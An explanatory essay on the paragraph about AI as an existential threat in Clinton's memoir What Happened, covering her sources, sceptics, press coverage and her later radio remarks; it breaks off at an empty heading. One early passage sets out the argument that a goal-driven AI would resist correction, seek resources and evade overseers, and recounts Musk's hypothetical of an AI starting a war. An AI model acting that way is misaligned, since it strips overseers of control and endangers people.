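# Hillary Clinton on artificial intelligence as a threat in What Happened (2017)

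## The warnings about AI that Clinton drew on, 2014 to 2017

Hillary Clinton's *What Happened*, published by Simon & Schuster on 12 September 2017, is a memoir of the 2016 US presidential election, which she lost to Donald Trump as the Democratic nominee. Most of its 512 pages are about the campaign and why she lost, but one paragraph, on page 241, discusses warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could become what she calls an "existential security threat". She names four people who had given such warnings: the physicist Stephen Hawking; Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX; Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft; and Sam Altman, then best known as an investor in start-ups.

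Philosophers and computer scientists had been working on the idea for years before any of the four took it up, and they had terms for it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A plague that killed a tenth of the world's people would not qualify if civilization could recover from it. Superintelligence means a machine intelligence that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, so a program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else does not count. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014, popularized the term. His definition, quoted in The Independent's *What is superintelligence?*, requires a machine that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters to them.

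The core argument starts with engineers building a system that is better than people at planning, programming and persuasion, and giving it a goal. Nobody knows how to write down everything people care about, so the goal will probably differ somewhat from what the engineers wanted. A system pursuing almost any goal will do better if it keeps running, keeps its goal unchanged and gets more money and computing power. It therefore has a reason to resist correction, even though no one meant to give it one. Because it plans better than the people overseeing it, they may notice the problem too late or be unable to stop it.

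An AI could cause harm without malice. Musk gave a crude example to a meeting of US governors in July 2017, according to a transcript published by The Singju Post. In his example, an AI told to maximize the value of a share portfolio bets on defence companies and against consumer companies, then starts a war.

The argument assumes that someone can build such a system soon enough to worry about, and that its builders won't have learned to control it by then. People dispute both assumptions.

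### Four warnings in ten months

The first warning came on 1 May 2014, when Hawking and three other scientists, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote in *The Independent* that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and possibly the last unless people learned to avoid the risks.

That summer, on 2 August, Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". On 24 October, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and compared developing it to summoning a demon.

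Hawking's best-remembered warning came a few weeks later. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reported his reply to an interviewer's question about his new speech system, which contained a basic form of AI. He said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". AFP (2014) dated the broadcast to Tuesday 2 December and added his reasoning that such a machine would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate", and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. According to CIO's *Stephen Hawking says AI could 'end human race'*, he saw no danger in the AI of the day but worried about what scientists might build later.

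The warnings gained some academic support in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risks and had both Hawking and Musk on its advisory board, drafted an open letter on AI research and circulated it at a conference in Puerto Rico. It published the letter on 12 January with more than 150 signatures, including those of Hawking, Musk, Russell, the founders of the AI company DeepMind and Google's Peter Norvig. The letter was much milder than anything Hawking or Musk had said alone. The signatories focused on the hope of ending disease and poverty, and called for research to make sure that AI systems "do what we want them to do". Only the attached twelve-page research agenda mentioned the possibility of losing control of a superintelligence.

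Signing that letter is weak evidence that someone believed in existential risk. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who circulated it, wanted wording that both camps could accept, and he found it. The signatories included Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who thought the press was hurting the field's reputation by dwelling on the dangers.

On 28 January 2015, while answering questions from the public on Reddit, Gates placed himself "in the camp that is concerned" about superintelligence. He expected that machines would first take over many jobs without being superintelligent, which would be good if people managed it well. A few decades later, they would be intelligent enough to worry about. He wrote that he agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. This is the mildest of the four warnings and the only one that begins with automation.

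Altman gave the bluntest warning. On 25 February 2015, when he was president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, he published a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, under the heading "Why you should fear machine intelligence". He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill everybody. In a second post he asked governments to regulate the technology. That December he and Musk helped to found OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory with the stated purpose of developing AI safely, so two of the four people Clinton cited were by then also involved in developing AI.

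### The sceptics' case

Many AI researchers, including Andrew Ng, thought these warnings were premature. Ng had helped start Google's deep learning project and was by then chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company. At a conference in San Jose in March 2015, he said that he didn't work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought killer robots might come in the far future, but that nobody could do useful work on the problem yet. He also thought the talk distracted from a problem that was already on its way, the loss of jobs to machines, and that universities, companies and governments should be discussing that instead.

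Ng's objection concerns only timing. A person can believe that a superintelligent machine would be dangerous and still think that worrying about it in 2015 was a waste of effort. Whether it was a waste depends on how long the safety work would take compared with building the machine, and nobody had good evidence about that. Some years later, Russell revised Ng's Mars comparison, writing that a better one was a plan to move the human race there with no thought for what people would breathe on arrival.

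### Washington and the Clinton campaign in 2016

Clinton's campaign released its technology programme on 28 June 2016. *Hillary Clinton's Initiative on Technology and Innovation* (2016) covers many subjects, including broadband, student loans, computer science teachers, patents and net neutrality, but does not use the words "artificial intelligence". It twice mentions "machine learning", the training of computers on data that underlies most modern AI, as a field in which the United States should lead the world. One mention lists it with high-performance computing and green energy, and the other with autonomous vehicles and blockchain. The closest the campaign came to addressing automation was a promise of more portable benefits "as the nature of work in America changes".

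IP-Watch's *Clinton Lays Out Presidential Tech & Innovation Plans* has long extracts from a fuller version of the programme, in which the campaign promised a Chief Innovation Advisor to clear away regulatory barriers to new products. Hillary for America's short policy page, *Technology and innovation*, does not even mention machine learning. None of these documents has anything about AI as a danger. They are good evidence of what Clinton was asking people to vote for, but not of what she worried about in private.

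In May 2016 the Obama administration's National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government, set up a subcommittee on machine learning and AI. On 12 October the council published the resulting report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, together with a plan for federally funded research. Another White House report, on AI, automation and the economy, followed on 20 December.

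The October report briefly discusses superintelligence. The council agreed with what it took to be the consensus of industry experts, that AI with the full range of human abilities was at least decades away. It concluded that long-term fears about superintelligent machines should have little effect on current policy. It thought the best preparation was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems and to fund research on more distant ones.

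Barack Obama said much the same in a conversation with Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, which *Wired* published that October. He described an algorithm whose only job was to get the nuclear codes and launch missiles, and said that if it could teach itself and was very good at that job, "then you've got problems". He joked that somebody should stand close to the power cord. But he had told his national security team to worry less, for now, about machines taking over the world than about hostile governments and groups breaking into computer systems.

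Megan Smith, Obama's chief technology officer from 2014 until January 2017, sounded less relaxed than he did. *Former U.S. CTO* (Shen, 2017) reported her saying in November 2017 that the "robot apocalypse" Hawking and Musk talked about "could happen". She proposed bringing a wider range of people into building AI and openly debating the values that should go into it.

### Musk, the governors and Zuckerberg, July 2017

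Clinton quotes only one warning word for word, Musk's claim that AI is "the greatest risk we face as a civilization". It appears to come from his talk to the National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island, on 15 July 2017.

Musk told the governors that he had access to the most advanced AI and that people should be really concerned about it. He wanted government to act early because he thought rules made after a disaster would come too late. He argued that any company that paused alone would lose to its rivals, so a regulator had to make all of them pause together. When John Hickenlooper, the Democratic governor of Colorado, asked what governors should do, Musk told him to start by learning as much as possible. Musk later proposed an ordinary regulatory agency that would find out what the companies were doing before writing rules.

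The governors were divided over Musk's warning. Hickenlooper told Spokane Public Radio (2017) that he had spent more time thinking about it than about anything else he had heard that weekend. Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, who had made a career of cutting regulations, told Musk he was surprised to hear him ask for rules before anyone knew what they were dealing with. Ducey could not see what policy makers might do except tell people to slow down. Musk replied that government should begin by getting some "insight", which only partly answered Ducey's fair question.

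Eight days after the talk, a viewer asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, about Musk's fears during a live video. Zuckerberg said that he did not understand people who drummed up doomsday scenarios, and called it "pretty irresponsible". He expected AI to improve lives within five to ten years by diagnosing diseases and making driving safer. Musk answered on Twitter on 25 July that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that "his understanding of the subject is limited". The exchange got far more attention than the regulatory proposal had, but it contained very little argument. Zuckerberg was talking about the next decade and Musk about a danger he gave no date for, so they could both have been right. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a more pointed criticism that month when he said that the famous people calling AI an existential threat tended not to work in AI.

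Musk seems not to have said the sentence in Clinton's book in quite that form. In the transcript at The Singju Post, Hickenlooper reads back his note about existential risk, and Musk replies that AI is "the biggest risk that we face as a civilization". *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement* (Higgins), originally a *Wall Street Journal* report, also has "biggest". *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'* (Morris, 2017), which *Fortune* put online that same afternoon, has "greatest" instead, and Fortune (2017) printed that version again on 4 August. Clinton's wording matches *Fortune*'s exactly. Musk may have used the same sentence on another occasion, but most likely Clinton, or someone helping her with the book, took it from press coverage of the Providence event.

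The changed adjective does not distort the meaning. If the line does come from Musk's talk in Providence, Clinton was still working on the paragraph on or after 15 July, at most 59 days before the book went on sale. The talk came eight months after the election, so it cannot have worried her as a candidate, though the warnings that Hawking, Gates, Altman and Musk had given by February 2015 could have.

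## What the passage says and what it leaves out

The paragraph on page 241 has eight sentences and fewer than 130 words. It comes near the end of "Sweating the Details", a chapter about policy and why Clinton's proposals made so little impression on voters. A few pages earlier she lists what she would have tried to do as president, such as building infrastructure, raising wages and taxing the richest 1% to pay for it. AI isn't on the list. She raises it only when she moves on to larger and less practical ideas, citing it and climate change as reasons for thinking "outside the box".

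Clinton introduces the subject as the long-term effects of automation and AI "both on employment and national security", and warns readers that she has a lot to say. Nearly all of what follows is about employment. She writes that about 400,000 steelworkers' jobs disappeared between 1962 and 2005, and that the main reason was new technology that let mills make the same amount of steel with fewer people, rather than Chinese competition. She expects more of this in other industries. Self-driving cars could displace millions of truckers and taxi drivers, and automation could put a third of American men aged 25 to 54 out of work by 2050. Just before the passage, she says she doesn't want to stop technology, because she thinks doing so "would cause more problems than it solves", but she wants it to work more for people than against them.

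### The passage, sentence by sentence

Clinton begins by saying that there is another angle to consider, so she presents the possible end of civilization as an addition to a discussion of jobs. She names Musk, Altman and Gates as technologists and Hawking as a physicist, and reports their warning that AI "could one day pose an existential security threat".

Clinton seems to have added the word "security" herself. Musk had talked about an existential threat, and Hawking and Altman had plainly meant the end of the human race. She doesn't define "existential security threat", which a former secretary of state might use for something smaller, such as an attack that could destroy the United States as a country. She had promised to cover national security, and this is the only place in the discussion where she does, so she may just have been classifying the warnings as a national security issue.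 Using one phrase for all four men's warnings also makes them sound more alike than they were, since Gates's had been much milder than Altman's.

Next she quotes Musk calling AI "the greatest risk we face as a civilization". Her wording matches the *Fortune* report by Morris, who wrote in the same sentence that Musk had called for "swift and decisive government intervention". Clinton omits that call, which is odd because it was meant for politicians.

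She then asks readers whether any film they have seen in which machines "start thinking for themselves" has ended well. She says that every time she went to Silicon Valley during the campaign, she "came home more alarmed about this". Her staff "lived in fear" that she would start talking about "the rise of the robots" at a town hall in Iowa, the state whose caucuses opened the presidential race. She doesn't say why, but presumably they thought she would sound like a crank.

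"Maybe I should have," she writes, then immediately drops the question with the words "in any case". She ends with a point hardly anyone would dispute, that policy makers need to keep up with technology "instead of always playing catch-up".

### What she heard in Silicon Valley

Four paragraphs before the passage, Clinton mentions a "series of alarming conversations with leading technologists". The warning she reports from them is that this could be the first great technological revolution to displace more jobs than it creates. In the passage itself she mentions visits to Silicon Valley but no conversations, and for the existential danger she cites four men whose views were available in newspapers. She doesn't write that technologists told her AI might end the world, though a reader could easily come away thinking so.

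It is unclear what alarmed her on those visits because "this" is ambiguous. It most naturally refers to existential danger, the subject of the three preceding sentences, but she could also have meant AI in general, including its effect on jobs. Readers at the time interpreted her differently. BIEN, an international network that promotes basic income, connected the staff's fear of an Iowa speech with job losses. Manning, in *Hillary Clinton Says She Should Have Addressed 'Rise of the Robots'*, traced Clinton's concerns about both automation and AI to the conversations.

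A line in the book's first chapter counts against BIEN's reading. Clinton lists the need for jobs "in the face of accelerating automation" among the challenges she had talked about "endlessly" on the campaign trail. "Endlessly" is probably an exaggeration, since her technology programme barely mentioned automation. But if she was already discussing it with voters, her staff had little reason to dread hearing about it in Iowa, and the joke makes more sense if they were afraid of something stranger.

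Clinton describes the conversations as being about jobs, though her alarm was probably about both jobs and existential danger. Someone in Silicon Valley may well have warned her in person about extinction, but she gives no name, date or remark.

### A third of American men

Clinton credits the 2050 estimate to "some economists". The most likely source is one economist, Lawrence Summers, Treasury Secretary under Bill Clinton. He published *Men Without Work*, a blog post about Nicholas Eberstadt's book of that name, on 26 September 2016, six weeks before the election. In it he expected "more than one-third of all men between 25 and 54" to be out of work at mid-century, which matches the fraction, ages and date in Clinton's estimate.

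Clinton's account of the cause matches Summers's less well, because she attributes all of the projected joblessness to automation. Summers began with the long rise in the share of men without work, which he linked to technology. If it continued in a straight line, about a quarter of men in that age group would not be working by mid-century. He gave four reasons for expecting worse. Technology would probably destroy jobs faster, starting with those of drivers and cashiers. Education and health were unlikely to improve as much as they had in the previous fifty years. Not working might be contagious, in which case it would grow exponentially. Marriage rates were also falling, and unmarried men were much more likely than married men to be out of work.

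She also writes that automation could "put" these men out of work, though many of them already had no job. Axios' *Summers* gives his figures for the share of men in that age group without jobs as 5% in 1968 and 15% at the time of the interview. His forecast is a rise of about 18 percentage points from that 15%, and the old trend accounts for roughly half of it. A speaker at a Brookings (2018) event on the future of work also simplified Summers, describing one of his projections as current trends plus a bigger effect from technology.

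*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds no widespread loss of jobs in US payroll data up to June 2026, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain. Most of the 22- to 25-year-olds are too young for Clinton's 25-to-54 bracket, and the paper found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

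### Alaska for America

Shortly before discussing automation, Clinton wonders whether she was too cautious about universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the government to everyone, with no conditions. Before she ran, she had read Peter Barnes's *With Liberty and Dividends for All*, which proposes paying every citizen a dividend from resources the country owns in common.

Alaska already does something like this with its oil money. According to Business Insider's *Hillary Clinton nearly ran for president on a policy of giving people*, Alaskans have received a cheque every year since 1982, usually for $1,000 to $2,000, and the fund that pays for the cheques held nearly $52 billion in 2015.

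Clinton and her husband spent weeks with her policy team on a national version that they would have called "Alaska for America". She writes that oil and gas from public land and fees for the public airwaves would not raise enough, and that larger sums would have to come from sources such as a tax on financial transactions or a price on carbon. The team could not make the numbers work. With roughly 300 million citizens, even $1,000 each would cost about $300 billion a year, nearly six times everything in Alaska's fund. She concluded that a meaningful dividend would require either a lot of new taxes or cuts to other important programmes. Reason's *Hillary Clinton's Flirtation with the Universal Basic Income* pointed out that libertarian supporters of a basic income like it because it could replace other programmes, which Clinton saw as a reason to drop the idea.

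According to Business Insider, she also told Ezra Klein, then editor-in-chief of Vox, that a dividend funded by fossil fuels might encourage the country to keep extracting them. That reason is compatible with the one in the book, where she mentions only the money.

In public she had been dismissive of basic income. When Daniel Roth of LinkedIn asked her about it in the summer of 2016, she said "I'm not ready to go there" and talked about creating jobs. BIEN quotes her calling the idea "just giving up" and doubting that it "works for a democracy".

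In the memoir she still calls shelving her basic income plan "the responsible decision", but wonders whether she should have "thrown caution to the wind" and worked out the details later. This regret is more substantial than her "Maybe I should have" about AI, because she had a specific proposal, a list of possible taxes and a reason for saying no. She had no proposal on AI. She regrets, at most, not having given a speech about it, and the only obstacle she mentions is her staff's nervousness. Many supporters of basic income in the technology industry see it as a remedy for jobs lost to automation, so she did have a half-developed answer to that problem, but none to the existential threat from AI.

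Clinton may have had both regrets partly because she lost. In *This Hillary Clinton would've won*, Spross repeated an observation by Russell Berman of *The Atlantic* that Clinton's team thought it was safe to be cautious because no one believed Trump could win. That explains the regret over basic income better than the regret over AI, because a promise of cash might have won votes in 2016, but it is hard to imagine many people changing their vote over existential risk.

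### Whether the reasoning holds up

Clinton supports the idea that AI could be an existential threat with the opinions of four famous men and the plots of films. The films aren't evidence for it, because some end well, including *Short Circuit* (1986) and *WALL-E* (2008), and even if none did, that would show only that screenwriters like writing villains. She is at least half joking, but she leads readers to worry about the wrong thing, a machine that starts having ideas of its own. The people who had worked on the problem were mainly afraid of a machine with a slightly wrong goal.

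Clinton doesn't explain how AI could cause a catastrophe, how likely one is or when it might come. The phrase "could one day" fits almost any probability or date. She argues more concretely about steel, where she gives a period, a number of jobs and a mechanism. She also proposes no law or agency, although both Musk and Altman had asked for regulation. In the next paragraph she suggests taxing net worth, expanding national service and redesigning job training, none of which would protect against a dangerous machine.

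Clinton's warning about AI is in tension with what she has just written about not trying to stop technology. That view is sensible for self-driving trucks, but if AI might be an existential threat, stopping or slowing some of it might solve more problems than it causes. She needed to say whether the view still held for a technology that could kill everyone, but she moves on without doing so.

In Clinton's defence, nobody can check everything personally, and a politician who can't follow the physics of a warhead can still sensibly act on what physicists tell her. She was also writing a memoir, not a policy paper, and her conclusion is modest enough to need very little support. Policy makers should keep up with AI if there is even a small chance that the four men are right, and its effect on jobs is reason enough even if they are wrong.

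Her alarm needs more support than her advice does, so it matters whom she cites. None of the four was an AI researcher. They also hadn't reached their views independently, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Gates had said he agreed with Musk, who advised the same institute as Hawking and had founded a laboratory with Altman.

However, two of them, Altman and Musk, were co-chairs of an AI laboratory when Clinton's book came out. OpenAI (2015) named them to the post when it announced the new laboratory on 11 December 2015, and a company timeline (OpenAI, 2024) dates Musk's resignation as co-chair to February 2018. Neither Gates nor Hawking was leading an AI laboratory.

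OpenAI published the timeline during a legal fight with Musk, so its summaries need some caution, but the timeline also reproduces messages from the time. In June 2017 Musk was receiving technical updates from Sutskever. On 13 July, two days before his talk to the governors, he discussed OpenAI's structure with its co-founder Greg Brockman, who reported that Musk thought a nonprofit "may not be the right one now". That autumn, according to the company, Musk demanded majority ownership and absolute control of a proposed for-profit version. He created a corporation for the purpose on 15 September, three days after *What Happened* went on sale. He also had an interest in Tesla's AI work, which OpenAI mentioned when it announced he would leave its board.

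Musk was better informed than a worried celebrity and also had more to gain. It's hard to know which should count for more. People who build a technology usually have a reason to play down its dangers, so a warning from one of them deserves attention. But warning that AI could end civilization is also a way to advertise how powerful it will be, and Musk wanted control of a laboratory that had promised to put "a good outcome for all" ahead of its own interests. Clinton could not have seen the private messages, but the names of the co-chairs had been public for 21 months. She doesn't tell her readers that two of the four people she cites were leading an effort to build advanced AI.

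Her most serious omission is the disagreement among experts. The passage doesn't mention that many AI researchers thought these warnings premature, or that Zuckerberg had publicly attacked Musk's warnings only days after the talk she seems to quote. When experts disagree, a non-expert needs some reason for siding with one group, and Clinton gives none. She could have mentioned the sceptics without undermining her case. Andrew Ng's objection, for example, was about timing, which her phrase "one day" leaves open. She could also have replaced one of the businessmen with Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who had signed Hawking's 2014 article. Naming him would have answered the complaint that only outsiders were worried.

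## How the press and AI risk commentators responded in 2017

Few reviewers seem to have noticed the passage when the book came out in September 2017. One who did, Manning of the online magazine *Inverse*, described Clinton as "dipping her toe into the A.I.-will-destroy-us-all pool" and compared her with Musk. Manning also included some of the disagreement that Clinton had left out, writing that luckily "technologists and scientists are notably less alarmist".

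That is too sweeping. The three technologists and one scientist Clinton had cited were all worried. Many others weren't, but Manning doesn't name any or give their reasons.

Manning leaves out whom Clinton was citing, so readers of the article could easily have missed the problem. The quotation begins at "Think about it", straight after the two sentences that name the four men and quote Musk. It stops at "Maybe I should have", just before the advice to policy makers. Manning quotes Musk separately, in different words, to show that Musk and Clinton think alike. Without the sentences on either side of the quotation, Clinton seems to be airing only a private fear, but she was also passing on other people's warnings and drawing a cautious conclusion from them.

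The headline, "Hillary Clinton Says She Should Have Addressed 'Rise of the Robots'", turns Clinton's "Maybe I should have" into a plain admission of a mistake. Manning includes the "maybe" when quoting her, so readers who finished the article could see the difference.

Clinton's abandoned basic income plan, two pages earlier in the book, seems to have attracted more coverage than the AI passage. The description of Vox's *What Hillary Clinton really thinks* (2017), an hour-long podcast released on publication day, begins with the plan and says she "almost ran a very different campaign". Business Insider, Reason, BIEN and Spross also wrote about it. A handful of articles isn't a proper count, but it would be surprising if the AI passage had received more coverage. The plan was news because a presidential candidate had spent weeks on a radical policy without disclosing it. The AI passage contained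 no policy, and all four warnings were already public.

### What Clinton told Hugh Hewitt

Clinton returned to AI ten weeks later, while promoting the book on the radio show of Hugh Hewitt, a conservative host. The interview aired on Wednesday 22 November (Washington Times, 2017). According to Becker's Hospital Review, a trade publication for hospital managers, Hewitt asked her about "big tech", and she talked about consumer privacy and then AI. She seems to have raised AI herself, which modestly supports her claim in the book that it alarmed her.

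Clinton told Hewitt that "a lot of really smart people", including Gates, Musk and Hawking, were "sounding an alarm that we're not hearing". She summed up their warning as "artificial intelligence is not our friend". Her own view was that AI could help Americans if "properly understood and contained", but that the country was "racing headfirst" into an era that would change how people live, think and relate to each other.

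Her main example was the driverless car. It "sounds like a great idea", she said, but it would put millions of truck drivers, parcel deliverers, cab drivers and Uber drivers out of work, and "we are totally unprepared for that". She also worried about surveillance. Brown's *Hillary Clinton Reveals How She Would Have Tackled the A.I. Era*, a second *Inverse* article, reports her warning that as more everyday objects go online, they will record more personal data, which "can be manipulated against us".

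On the radio, Clinton cited three men best known for warning about the end of humanity, but she illustrated their alarm with unemployment and privacy, neither of which is an existential risk. She also dropped Altman, who had written most bluntly about extinction, from her list. In the book, she had kept the existential threat separate from jobs.

The men she named were familiar with her examples. Gates had begun his 2015 warning with jobs. Musk saw a "pretty good chance" that automation would force governments to pay a basic income, according to Tracy in *Hillary Clinton says the U.S. isn’t ready for the impact of AI* (Daily Dot). But Musk was an awkward ally for Clinton on driverless cars because he was one of their biggest advocates. Tracy also cites an estimate that fully autonomous vehicles could save up to 1.5 million lives over fifty years. Clinton's worry about drivers' jobs is reasonable,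 but it has to be weighed against that benefit.

Nothing in the interview suggests that Clinton had changed her mind about the existential threat. She was answering a general question about technology companies, and jobs and privacy are easier to explain on the radio than superintelligence. She may also have avoided the subject for the same reason her staff had dreaded her raising it in Iowa.

Another exchange in the interview bears on that possibility. Hewitt had wanted Clinton on his show during the campaign, but her staff had refused. The Washington Free Beacon's *Clinton Takes 'Responsibility' for Campaign Attacking Reporters* records him asking whether they had protected her too much. She replied that "probably I did have my guard up too much" and that those days were over. In her newly published book, she had wondered whether she should have talked about the rise of the robots, but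 when the interview gave her a chance to do so, she talked about delivery drivers.

### A commission that was not in the book

Clinton told Hewitt that if she had become president, she would have wanted "a kind of blue ribbon commission" of people with many kinds of expertise to say what America's AI policy should be. She had proposed nothing so definite in the book's passage on AI.

A blue ribbon commission is a panel of experts and other notable people, independent of party, that a government sets up to look into a major problem. Brown's examples are the Warren Commission of 1963, which investigated the assassination of John F. Kennedy, and the Iraq Study Group, which recommended ways out of the Iraq war in 2006. Such a commission normally investigates and advises. It could not have licensed an AI laboratory or stopped one from building something dangerous, so Clinton's idea was much weaker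 than the regulatory agency Musk had asked for in July, but it resembled his first step, which was for government to find out what was going on.

Clinton's own account is the only evidence that she planned a commission on AI. Her June 2016 technology programme did not include one. She may still have intended to set one up, since candidates don't publish every idea they have, and a commission would have been cheap and fairly uncontroversial for a new president to announce.

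Two of the reports described the commission slightly inaccurately. Brown begins by writing that Clinton would have "enacted a plan" for AI, when she had proposed to ask other people what the plan should be. Tracy writes that the commission would have let Americans decide the policy, but Clinton had described a panel of experts.

Brown also provides a contrast with the Trump administration. In March 2017 Steven Mnuchin, Trump's Treasury Secretary, said that the loss of jobs to AI was "not even on our radar screen" and put it fifty to a hundred years away. On jobs, then, Clinton was asking for attention that the administration wasn't giving.

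### "Not our friend"

When Clinton said that day that "artificial intelligence is not our friend", she was describing what Gates, Musk and Hawking thought. Her sentence begins "And their alarm is". Becker's, Brown and Tracy all kept those opening words, but Business Insider's headline presented the quote as her own view.

The headline attributes the statement to the wrong person, though it is roughly right about Clinton's sympathies. Her complaint that nobody was hearing the alarm implies that she thought it deserved attention. But her own position was more conditional, since she thought AI could be useful if people understood and contained it.

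"Not our friend" is a poor summary of what the three men had said. Hawking had warned of the end of the human race, but the phrase also covers a machine that takes a trucker's job or sells his location to advertisers. That made it easy for Clinton to move from the men's warnings to her own examples without seeming to change the subject.

When Clinton said "totally unprepared", the words "for that" referred to the millions of people who would lose their jobs. Tracy's article joins the phrase to her earlier remark about "racing headfirst", which makes the country unprepared for the whole new era of AI. Clinton didn't make that broader claim, though she might well have agreed with it.

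Tracy also begins by saying that "super-intelligent robots" keep both Musk and Clinton awake at night. Tracy then reports that Clinton's concerns were jobs and surveillance, and later says that Hawking and Musk worry more about superhuman computers taking over. So Tracy had noticed the difference between Clinton's examples and the men's warnings, but the opening sentence obscures it.

Some coverage further removed from the interview was even less accurate. Christian Today's *Hillary Clinton expresses anxiety over advancement in artificial intelligence*, which relied on a report by The Verge, quotes Clinton as saying that AI could "inevitably" become a serious social and economic threat to humanity. Analytics India Magazine's *Hillary Clinton Issues Warning Against Extensive Use Of AI* has a summary in which she warns of "chaos". Neither claim matches the remarks that Becker's, Brown and Tracy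 quote. According to a note beneath the magazine's summary, an AI helped draft it.

Becker's is the most reliable of the group. Its reporter mentions the question, quotes Clinton at length and hardly interprets her at all.

Some political reporters left her remarks on AI out of their coverage of the interview. The Washington Times concentrated on her description of Trump as a "reality TV candidate", on James Comey, the FBI director whom Trump had fired, and on Russian interference in the election. It also quoted her complaint that the technology companies hadn't "come clean" about what had happened "on their watch", but she was talking about 2016, not AI. The Free Beacon focused on how her campaign had treated reporters who covered her private email server.

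### Jack Clark and Christopher Eldred

The remarks reached people who followed AI closely. Clark (2017) reported them on 27 November in *Import AI*, his newsletter on AI research, under a heading about the United States being "totally unprepared" for AI's impact. His biography lists him as policy director of OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, another AI company, so he was well placed to notice a politician talking about existential risk. He described Clinton as nervous about the pace of AI and its economic effects, but didn't report any concern about existential risk or mention the book.

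Clark was more interested in the commission. He wrote that Britain, China and other countries were preparing national AI policies while the United States was quiet, and that things might have been different under Clinton. In the same issue he reported that the British government had announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which it called a "world-first advisory body". He also passed on a warning from The Register, a technology news site, that Britain already had a great many data advisory bodies. He thought it would take a year or two to tell whether the new centre was useful or "just another paper-producing machine", a doubt that also applies to Clinton's commission.

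Clark's item prompted Christopher Eldred's blog post of 5 December 2017, *Hillary Clinton's Narrow AI Take*, the only extended criticism of Clinton's remarks from that period that is easy to find. The post begins with Clark's report and links to the full transcript. Eldred was pleased at first that such a well-known politician was talking about AI, but after reading her remarks he was "vexed" that she treated it as a single threat that a single policy could meet.

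Eldred thought this mistake was common. People who knew little about AI pictured the robots in *Terminator*. Some leading experts focused on superintelligence, and he thought they made a strong case. Others were horrified by bias in algorithms, and others, like Clinton, were certain that many people would suddenly lose their jobs. Eldred argued that AI was all of these problems and more. It affected cybersecurity, warfare, transport, policing and privacy, and he believed it would eventually pose an existential risk. He asked how one commission could produce a unified policy for all of that.

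This is somewhat unfair to Clinton, who had raised two quite different problems and wanted people "from all kinds of expertise". A commission can write separate chapters on trucking and privacy and send them to different departments, instead of recommending one law. Eldred is more convincing about what happens after the commission ends, because AI would keep changing and legislators in every field would still need to understand it. He wanted "a massive uploading of knowledge" about AI into the minds of the people who write the laws, and admitted he didn't know how to do it.

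Eldred was responding only to the interview, not to the book. His complaint about Hollywood hardly applies to what Clinton told Hewitt, but it fits her question in the book's passage about films in which machines start thinking for themselves. Her conclusion in that passage, that policy makers need to keep up with technology, is close to his own.

Spreading knowledge through government would probably help most with problems existing departments already handle. Transport officials who understood driverless cars could write better rules for them. It is less clear who would be responsible for a laboratory close to building a superintelligence, since that isn't a matter of transport, policing or employment. If that danger is real, there is a case for a dedicated body, as Musk had proposed, and Eldred's objection to treating AI as a single threat is weaker.

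### Megan Smith and the people concerned with existential risk

Megan Smith, Obama's former chief technology officer, spoke more directly about the existential threat than Clinton did on the radio. Smith was speaking at a *Fortune* conference in California on 14 November, eight days before Clinton's interview aired. In Shen's report she doesn't mention Clinton or the book, so her remarks aren't a response to either. They do show how another senior Democratic official was talking about the same warnings that autumn.

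Smith hedged her remark that a "robot apocalypse" could happen. She said of Hawking and Musk, "maybe they're right, maybe they're not", and added "let's at least try". She wanted discussions about AI weapons and how people could control them, but conceded that "even then we might not be able to". The headline on Shen's article, which presents it as a guide to stopping the apocalypse, is much more confident than Smith was.

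Smith's proposal to broaden participation rested partly on a claim by her business partner, Puneet Kaur Ahira, that about 10,000 people in roughly seven countries were writing the code for all of the world's AI. Ahira also said that developers were training systems on "very biased" data. Broader participation might well reduce that bias and improve the debate about what values an AI should have. It would do less about the technical problem behind the existential warnings, because a diverse team can also build a machine whose goal is slightly wrong. Still, Smith offered a proposal with a reason for it, and she stated the danger openly while admitting she didn't know whether it was real, as Clinton could have done with Hewitt in two sentences.

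People who worked on existential risk had reason to be interested in the passage, because a former Secretary of State and presidential nominee had repeated their central worry in a widely read book. Yet it is hard to find any discussion of it from 2017 in the newsletters of AI safety organisations or on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where they debate such things. They may have discussed it elsewhere, not thought one paragraph worth a post, or not known about it, so it is unclear whether they were pleased or embarrassed by it.

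Pablo Stafforini, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, included Clinton's whole paragraph in his online collection of quotations, with the four names at the beginning and the advice to policy makers at the end, both of which *Inverse* had cut. He filed it under the four men's names and under "Artificial Intelligence" and "Existential Risk". The last label implies the stronger meaning of "existential security threat", a phrase Clinton left undefined. Stafforini added no comment, so the entry doesn't show what he thought of the paragraph.

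## Clinton's later statements and the government's record, 2018 to 2026

In her later remarks on AI, Clinton mostly repeated her advice in *What Happened* that policy makers should keep up with technology. The dangers she clearly described were more immediate than extinction.

### Elections and China

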